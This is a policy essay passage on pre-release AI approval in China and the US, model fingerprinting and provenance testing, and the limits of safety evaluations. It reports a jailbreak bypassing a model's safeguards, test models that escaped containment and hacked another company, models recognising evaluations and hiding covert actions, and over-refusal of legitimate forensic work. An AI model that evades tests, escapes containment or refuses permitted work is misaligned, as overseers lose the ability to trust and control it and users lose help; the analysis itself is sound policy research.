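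## AI models that need approval before release

Countries that banned DeepSeek's models had allowed them until then. In China, by contrast, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until the government has accepted it. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its officials began to influence when the most powerful American models were released and who could use them first.

China has run its system since 2023 and publishes its pass marks and a list of accepted services. The American system is a few months old and mostly secret.

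### What China's rules cover

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

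The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A university can do research on an unfiled model, a bank can use one internally, and a company can sell one to customers abroad. Suppose Norfield, the invented developer of the model Tern, were a Chinese company. It would have to file before opening a Tern chatbot to the public, but a hospital could run Tern for its own doctors without filing.

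Because the rules regulate services, they don't expressly require a filing from a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Chinese companies have published many powerful open-weight models since 2023.

### Test questions and pass marks

The rules don't specify how safe a service has to be. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, filled this gap with a document that lists 31 risks, and a national standard with much the same requirements followed in November 2025. The company writes its own bank of test questions and tries its model on samples from it:

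| Type of question | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The numbers of questions are minimums. The last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything, because the model has to answer ordinary questions about, for example, China's history, political system and ethnic groups.

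The 2024 document also bars companies from using a training data source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. In a random sample of 4,000 items from the whole training set, at least 96% must be acceptable.

A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. This limit may be tolerable for offensive or politically awkward text, where each bad answer does a little harm, but it would be far too lax for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because a single correct answer could be enough. The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination and people's legal rights, so passing the test is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous in the sense used in the earlier worked example.

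### How a filing became a permission

The 2023 rules require a filing and never mention approval. For the procedure they refer to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company launch first and file within ten working days. A draft from April 2023 would have required the security assessment before launch, but the final text dropped those words. The CAC nevertheless set up a separate filing for language models, which companies complete before they launch:

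1. The company tests its model, or hires an outside firm to do it, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tests the model and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public register.

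A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a simpler procedure, called registration, at the provincial office. Registration covers only apps that call the filed model directly, so a company that has fine-tuned the model will generally need its own filing.

China probably calls the process "filing" because, under its Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's own rules can require companies to file but can't create a new licence. The distinction makes little difference to a company that can't launch without a filing number. Local regulators have also penalised websites that offered unfiled models. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against AI misuse whose targets included unfiled services, and reported action against more than 3,500 apps and other products. Many of these had broken other rules, so the total doesn't measure how common evasion is, but a list of accepted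 services does seem to need a lot of enforcement.

Chinese law firms commonly tell clients to allow three to six months for the review. With the invented figures used earlier, an allowlist is the better choice only if a ban would take more than 3.75 months. A review of three to six months would raise that threshold to between about 9 and 18 months. The wait can also be unpredictable. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with many questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had to ask its competitors what to change.

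The register grew from 117 services in March 2024 to 302 at the end of that year and 611 by November 1, 2025, when local offices had also registered 306 apps. So the procedure hasn't kept the market small. It's harder to tell whether it has kept some companies out, because the CAC doesn't publish the services it rejects. It probably does keep out foreign companies. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that Apple would face a long and difficult process unless it worked with a Chinese partner.

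The filing's effect on content is easier to see. In 2025 tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The filing can't be the only cause, because Chinese internet companies had to censor their services long before 2023. CAISI ran the published weights on its own computers, so people outside China who download a model may get political behaviour that its developer trained into it for the Chinese market.

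### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly tried a similar requirement in March 2024. On March 1 its IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any AI model that was "under-tested" or unreliable, and to label such models as fallible. Days earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered the government with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory did not explain how to decide which models were under-tested or how permission would be granted, and founders of AI companies objected at once. A minister then said that it was aimed at large platforms and not at start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with an advisory that kept the labeling requirement but dropped the permission requirement. The episode was too short to show how such a rule affects a market, but it does show that a government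 can gain little by requiring permission before it has decided what it would examine.

### The US executive order of June 2, 2026

The US system began in spring 2026 with concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a draft order in May asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, shortened this to at most 30 days.

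Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence, from which the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

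- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order doesn't say how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

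The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not rule out requiring permission under other laws, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

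Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that is suing for the government's records. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

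The directive did not bar Americans from using either model. But US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the directive applied to foreigners wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to do this in real time. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

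A rule about some users can thus become a total ban when the provider can't tell those users from the rest. Regulators could avoid this by finding out what a provider can check before they write the order, or by giving it a few days to build the check, but Commerce did neither. A bank that already verifies its customers' passports could have followed the same order easily.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, that the government had described the problem only verbally. The company disputed that such a narrow failure justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

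The two sides then negotiated in private. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the directive still disrupted some legitimate work after the ban ended.

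### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still off, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

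OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20, and that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend against cyberattacks. It called the preview the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

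On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The government's request had therefore delayed the model's public release by at least 12 days. The delay was short compared with the Chinese procedure, but OpenAI didn't know at the start how long it would last or what would end it.

### The framework nobody has published

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of August 1. Three days later they went through it with invited companies, among them Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report of August 4 based on people briefed at the meetings, contains most of what outsiders know:

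- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it defines neither of these conditions clearly.
- It leaves out open models, and says that nothing in it should restrict them once their developers have released them.
- During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.
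- Officials from several parts of the administration do the review, and no single agency is responsible for it.

They also encouraged companies to hand over models that are nearly ready for release. The government then tests roughly what customers will get, which makes the results more useful. But the review can't run alongside the last months of development, so each day it takes is more likely to delay the launch. The limit on employees' access also slows work on the next model if the company was using this one to help build it.

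Officials also gained a say in who gets models early. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users of their strongest models through their own cybersecurity programmes. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could have access. A White House official responded that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. The names of the trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them are not public, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it is not publicly known whether foreign governments can qualify.

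In an August 3 letter, five Democratic senators asked for the standards, the legal basis and an appeal procedure (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Protect Democracy sued on September 1. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the president a letter from more than two dozen groups on the left and right, urging him to release the framework. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, starting with which models it covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. As of December 2026, the American government has a procedure for reviewing the most powerful models before release, but no statute sets its terms and most developers can't read it.

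### Whether this is licensing

The administration says companies cooperate voluntarily under the order to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The order's text supports this, since much of it is about protecting government networks and repairing software flaws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also presents it mainly as a cybersecurity measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. It warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

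On the night of the directive, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. When the controls ended, it asked for rules that apply equally to all developers of frontier models. The company has an interest in this, since it had just lost 18 days of sales while its competitors kept selling, and large companies can follow detailed rules more easily than small ones. But it had taken much the same position before the directive.

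Think tanks on the right and left call the arrangement de facto licensing. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the regime isn't voluntary and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that what happened to Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner also wrote this piece, so the two articles are not independent support for the phrase. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

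Guha and colleagues define licensing as permission to do what the law otherwise prohibits. That definition favours the administration, because no law prohibited OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The answer is different under the default rule, because GPT-5.6 stayed with 20 partners until officials approved a wider release. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). His wording is hard to reconcile with the view that the government doesn't give approvals.

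The critics therefore seem right about June and early July, when the two companies' strongest models were in effect on an allowlist. Their claim is less certain for the months since. The system is voluntary if a developer has declined a review and launched without consequences, but outsiders can't tell whether any developer has tried, because there is no published framework or list of reviews. The United States still has no approval requirement for open models or for companies with less advanced models.

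Neither China nor the United States had a law that created a licence for AI models, so China called its permission a filing and the United States called its permission voluntary. Companies in both countries had to judge from how officials behaved whether they could launch a model without an answer.

### Speed

The June directive took effect three days after the models' release, while the Department of Homeland Security took 18 months to bar DeepSeek from civilian agencies. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, acting within three days would have been an excellent result and would strengthen the case for a denylist of hosted models. But acting that quickly left no time to check the evidence with the developer. An emergency power should probably come with a short deadline for that check, so that a mistaken order lasts days rather than weeks.

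Under the framework, the public might wait 30 days for the review and then perhaps another 12 while trusted partners use the model, as with GPT-5.6. On the invented figures, the break-even point would be about 4.9 months, close to the 3.75 months for a one-month review and much lower than for a Chinese filing. This depends on officials finishing the review within 30 days. The order doesn't penalise them for taking longer, and a developer that fears their displeasure is unlikely to launch before they finish.

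### Secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well on them, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help hackers. So the order classifies the tests. But it doesn't classify the framework. A White House official quoted by Axios in August didn't claim otherwise, saying only that being unclassified was no reason to broadcast the framework to everyone.

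China's system shows that a government can publish the rules of its test, including the number of questions, the subjects and the pass marks, while keeping officials' own questions secret. A company that fails may still not learn why. The United States could publish at least as much: what makes a model subject to approval, who decides, how long the decision can take, and how a company can contest the result.

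Secrecy also favours the companies that officials briefed. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Most of these developers have no model powerful enough to be covered, so the immediate harm is small. The harm is greater for a company whose next model might cross the threshold, because its investors can't estimate the delay and its engineers can't prepare for the tests.

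Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carries out the order. Outsiders could use CAISI's report on DeepSeek to judge whether a ban made sense, but they will have no comparable report on models that go through the new review.

### Chilling and leverage

The senators predict in their letter that developers will delay releases and that customers will avoid building American models into important work, because access could end without notice. They add that companies may turn to Chinese models instead. As evidence, they cite a Chinese AI developer, already under US export restrictions, whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because AI developers' share prices move for many reasons, and the senators do not compare the company with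 others or say how long the rise took.

Its other, more telling example is from July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help with the forensic work. Those refusals may have had nothing to do with the government. But Anthropic's case shows what the senators fear, because the company got its ban lifted partly by adding a classifier that makes its model refuse more harmless requests. When an allowlist's criteria are unknown, every developer has a reason to make its models refuse too much, and the users this hurts are often the defenders the order was meant to help.

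No evidence yet shows that the American system has stopped anyone from building a model. But the evidence covers only two large companies over a few months, and both had already finished the models in question. The medical device studies suggest that most of the loss would come later, from products that companies decide not to start, and it is too early to have observed that.

Officials who control access can ask for other things too. When the controls on its models ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to new models and safeguards, assign staff to joint work and provide significant computing power for government research. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Anthropic made the offer after more than two weeks without its best products, while it was also fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A company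 in that position can't easily refuse, though the measures may all be sensible and Anthropic may have wanted to offer them anyway. The senators asked the administration how it records changes to a model that it requests under the threat of export controls.

Choosing the trusted partners also gives officials leverage over customers. A bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems first. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. No one has reported anything like this, and publishing the partners' names would make it much harder to do.

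In China, the declared purpose of the rules is to give the government leverage over content, and their first principle is that generative AI must uphold "core socialist values". Governments tend to use approval systems to test for whatever they care about most. This is a reason for a democratic legislature to specify in the law which dangers officials may consider, and to exclude political content, but it is not a reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities.

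### The models left outside

Both systems are strictest for the models that least need prior approval. China requires a filing for public chatbots, which it could order offline within hours, but a developer can publish weights for users abroad without one. The American framework covers closed models but not open ones. On the earlier figures, the case for an allowlist was much stronger for open-weight models.

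Open-weight models are exempt for practical reasons. Open-source developers strongly oppose such rules, and a voluntary American review has little influence over Chinese companies, which publish the best open-weight models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Among American developers' models, the extension would cover those where a review could prevent the most harm.

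Neither country's experience shows how many dangerous models a review catches, which matters most in choosing between an allowlist and a denylist. China's test isn't designed to find such models, and the CAC doesn't publish its refusals. The US government has published no results from its reviews, and a company's researchers found the one safeguard failure known to have led to a withdrawal after the model was on sale.

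## Whether tests can identify a model and show it is safe

China and the United States now review AI models before release, but they publish too little to show whether their tests work. Researchers have published far more about the two things a list requires, which are telling whether a given system is the listed model and measuring whether that model belongs on the list.

### Exact copies

A regulator can recognise an exact copy of a model by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Different files almost never share a code, so a cloud company could quickly check a customer's upload against a list. But changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different code, so comparing the codes doesn't reveal that the two files are related.

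People often change a model's weights for ordinary reasons. Many compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to store each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. The compressed model may behave much like the original, but its hash is different.

Any change to a model's file changes its hash. An allowlist still works, because a matching hash shows that the file is the one the regulator approved, and everything else counts as unapproved. On a denylist, a hash identifies only unchanged copies of the banned file. Under either list, outsiders can't calculate the hash of a hosted model because they see its answers and not its weights, so the regulator would need a right to inspect the provider's servers.

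There are many altered copies of AI models. Hugging Face passed one million models in September 2024 and two million in 2025. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone. Banning Qwen models by hash would require a separate entry for each one, and anyone could make another in an afternoon.

### Fingerprints

Researchers have therefore looked for fingerprints, which are features that survive when somebody modifies a model. A developer can plant one before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Other fingerprints are intrinsic patterns that training leaves in a model's weights and behaviour, and models derived from it inherit them.

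Some planted fingerprints disappear easily. In *DNF* (2026), two rounds of further training on about 5,000 examples each cut detection of one planted fingerprint to 0% but left another at 100%. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of the second method unreliable and reported nearly 100% detection for its own new method, even after the model was merged with another. Papers like these usually find that the method they introduce beats its rivals, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

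Planted fingerprints are also of little use for a denylist, because a developer that expects a ban has no reason to plant one. But a regulator that keeps an allowlist could require a fingerprint as a condition of approval.

Intrinsic fingerprints work without the developer's help. The method in *SELF* (2025) matched a Llama 2 model to its original even after heavy fine-tuning had badly degraded the model's performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that its method gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, while two weight-based methods gave clearly lower scores for some of them.

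These experiments mostly involve mild changes to small models. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on four public datasets and uses 38,400 examples from one of them. A well-funded company could retrain a model on far more data.

### Tests of descent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs neither the weights nor a planted fingerprint. It works as follows:

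1. The tester sends the suspect model and its possible parent the same random short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess.
2. The tester counts how often the two models give the same next token, which is a word or a piece of one.
3. The tester repeats the count for the suspect and a group of unrelated control models.
4. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the tester concludes that it is a derivative. A statistical correction keeps the risk of a false match through chance alone at 5%.

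When Nikolić and colleagues ran their test on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the links it reported between models were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and they expect the test to work less well when someone is. The test can also wrongly link two models trained on similar data.

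*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for having no guaranteed limit on errors. Its own test returns a set of a model's likely relatives. When two of the 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it included at least one wrong model for every ten tests.

Errors at this rate might be acceptable when officials already suspect a particular model, but would be a serious problem when searching a whole repository. Suppose 1,000 of Hugging Face's two million models descend from Tern, the invented model from the earlier example. A test that finds 85% of them would miss 150. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unrelated models, it would flag about 2,000 of them, and 70% of all the models it flagged would be unrelated to Tern. The regulator could use the test to choose which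 models to investigate, but would need better evidence before banning one.

Better tests wouldn't settle what counts as a derivative. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests mergers in which the fingerprinted model has a weight of 10% to 90%. A statute would have to specify whether a merged model counts as a derivative of Tern if Tern's weight in it is only 10%.

### Distillation

A model distilled from Tern is trained only on Tern's answers. It may have a different size and design, and none of its weights come from Tern, so no hash or weight-based fingerprint can reveal the connection.

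A test that compares answers might detect a resemblance, but this is weak evidence of distillation, because chatbots' answers are all over the internet and a developer can train on Tern's text without knowing it. Nikolić and colleagues tested for ordinary customisation, so their error rates don't apply to distilled models. The original model's provider can find better evidence by looking for accounts that request huge numbers of answers. A regulator would need those records, but a provider that accuses a competitor has an interest in the result.

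Distillation also doesn't copy everything. If Tern is dangerous because it can attack electricity grids, a small model trained on Tern's answers about cooking isn't dangerous for that reason. For distilled models, a rule based on what the new model can do makes more sense than one based on which model it was distilled from.

### Models of unknown origin

Suppose the regulator has banned Tern, and a company offers a model, Heron, whose origin nobody can establish. Under a denylist, Heron is legal until the regulator proves that it descends from Tern or gathers enough evidence to ban it separately. Under an allowlist, Heron is illegal until its developer applies for approval and the regulator grants it. The regulator can ask for training records, and if they are missing or unconvincing, it can test Heron as a new model or refuse it.

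This advantage of an allowlist is smaller if approvals also cover derivatives of an approved model. Developers would then gain by passing off unrelated models as derivatives, and a test that wrongly confirmed the relationship would let an untested model onto the market.

Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model without permission, so enforcing either list depends mainly on cloud companies, model repositories, app stores and employers. They can easily enforce an allowlist by refusing any file whose hash isn't on it. Under a denylist, they would have to test whether each file descends from any banned model. Some rules also require a provider to check who its users are. Anthropic had no reliable way to do this in June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

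### What a safety evaluation measures

Testers usually study three things about a model before its release. They measure its dangerous capabilities by giving it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They test its safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from it, which is called red-teaming. They also look at how it behaves when it could deceive its users or exceed its instructions.

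Tests can support a denylist entry more firmly than an allowlist approval. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

### Time, cost and access

Anthropic says its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations red-teamed Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours over several weeks before the model launched in June 2026. For example, 3,000 hours is three weeks' work for 25 people and would cost $600,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, well within the $5 million allowed for a review in the earlier worked example.

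However, the cost of computing for these tests is growing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that most tests of AI agents limit how much computation the agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. AISI's results from March 2026 suggested that modest limits understated models' hacking abilities. A criminal gang or a foreign government could spend more than the test allowed, so a regulator has to decide how large an attacker's budget to simulate.

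Testers are also running out of hard enough tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Skilled people have to write and check new tasks, and a regulator with a 30-day deadline would need the tasks ready before the model arrived.

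Developers can run all of these tests, but they have an interest in passing. Outside testers depend on the access they get. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, a critique titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British institute had received only shallow access, and warned that users with more time might find abilities that such testers miss. Access has improved since then. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator could avoid this problem by seeing the evidence itself and keeping it confidential.

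Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. California is creating a class of government-credentialed auditors, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no developer has to hire one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A government that adopted an allowlist today would probably have to borrow many of its testers from AI companies and the few organisations that already work with them.

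Testing can also cause harm before anyone applies for approval. The models that escaped OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An approval rule that applies only at release wouldn't have covered those models, so a regulator would also need rules on how developers contain models during tests.

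### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

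Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, and nobody can tell from the 0.4% rate how much.

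This affects tests of behaviour most. It could also distort tests of ability if a model deliberately did badly, but testers can check for that by training the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. In the formula from the theory of wrong approvals, both problems raise m, the share of dangerous models that a review misses. The increase may be largest for the most capable models, which a regulator most wants to catch.

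### Choosing a pass mark

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in June 2026 was mainly about how good a safeguard has to be. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a method that broadly unlocks its hacking abilities. The government acted on a report of a narrow jailbreak that worked in a particular situation. Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

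A regulator could choose among several pass marks:

- **No jailbreak of any kind.** If Anthropic is right, every advanced model fails, and the allowlist becomes a ban on new models.
- **No universal jailbreak found.** Fable 5 passed this test, but the result depends on how hard the testers tried.
- **No more danger than existing models.** Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report showed.
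- **No threat of damage above a set amount.** A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would let officials block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

A search that finds no universal jailbreak offers less assurance than it seems to. If testers search for 3,000 hours and find none, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the discovery rate at one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, equally skilled attackers could find 100 in 100,000 hours on the released model. Anthropic thought that somebody would eventually find one. It relied on making jailbreaks difficult and on monitoring users to stop those that succeeded, and it kept customer data for 30 days to support this monitoring.

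Comparing a new model with existing ones fits the earlier formula, which counts only the harm a release adds. But if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the added danger can become large over many approvals. One company's careless release would also lower the standard for everyone else. A regulator could prevent both problems by comparing new models with a fixed reference model instead of the newest one on sale.

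The damage test is very hard to apply because officials would have to forecast what criminals will do with a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

Some critics reject this approach because they think some capabilities are too dangerous to release behind safeguards known to be imperfect. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, a filter that stops 99% of attempts may still let through one that succeeds. Anthropic had recently taken a similar position when it held back Mythos because it judged the model too dangerous (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the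 company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, yet it released a public version less than three months later. It may have built much better safeguards in that time, but it decided for itself when they were good enough.

Both sides are right about different dangers. An imperfect safeguard can reduce the harm from ordinary hacking to a tolerable level, because defenders can repair systems and a provider can cut off an attacker. But if one successful misuse of a model could kill millions of people, the regulator should judge the model as if its safeguards had failed. It should do the same for any model with published weights, because users can train the safeguards away and no provider monitors how they use the model.

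The government had not published a pass mark before it acted. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Commerce Secretary mentioned only two weeks later, in a June 26 letter, that Anthropic had committed to work on protocols and standards for security assessments. Whatever the right mark was, the government should have chosen it before deciding that the model had failed.

### Which models to test

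No regulator can spend thousands of hours on each of two million models, so it needs a trigger that selects which ones to examine. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (SB 53) requires the California Department of Technology, when reviewing the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria work equally well for an approval rule.

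SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model can therefore exceed the threshold after its release. Outsiders have to guess the count, though developers can estimate it in advance.

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. An allowlist with a threshold of 10^26 operations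 might therefore have caught those two models, which the government worried about in June, but it would have missed most of Anthropic's others.

A lower threshold would catch more of them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure weakens this comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above 10^25. The number of models would also be manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

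Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, as the Institute for Law & AI warned in its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). If developers became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more harmless models from less efficient developers.

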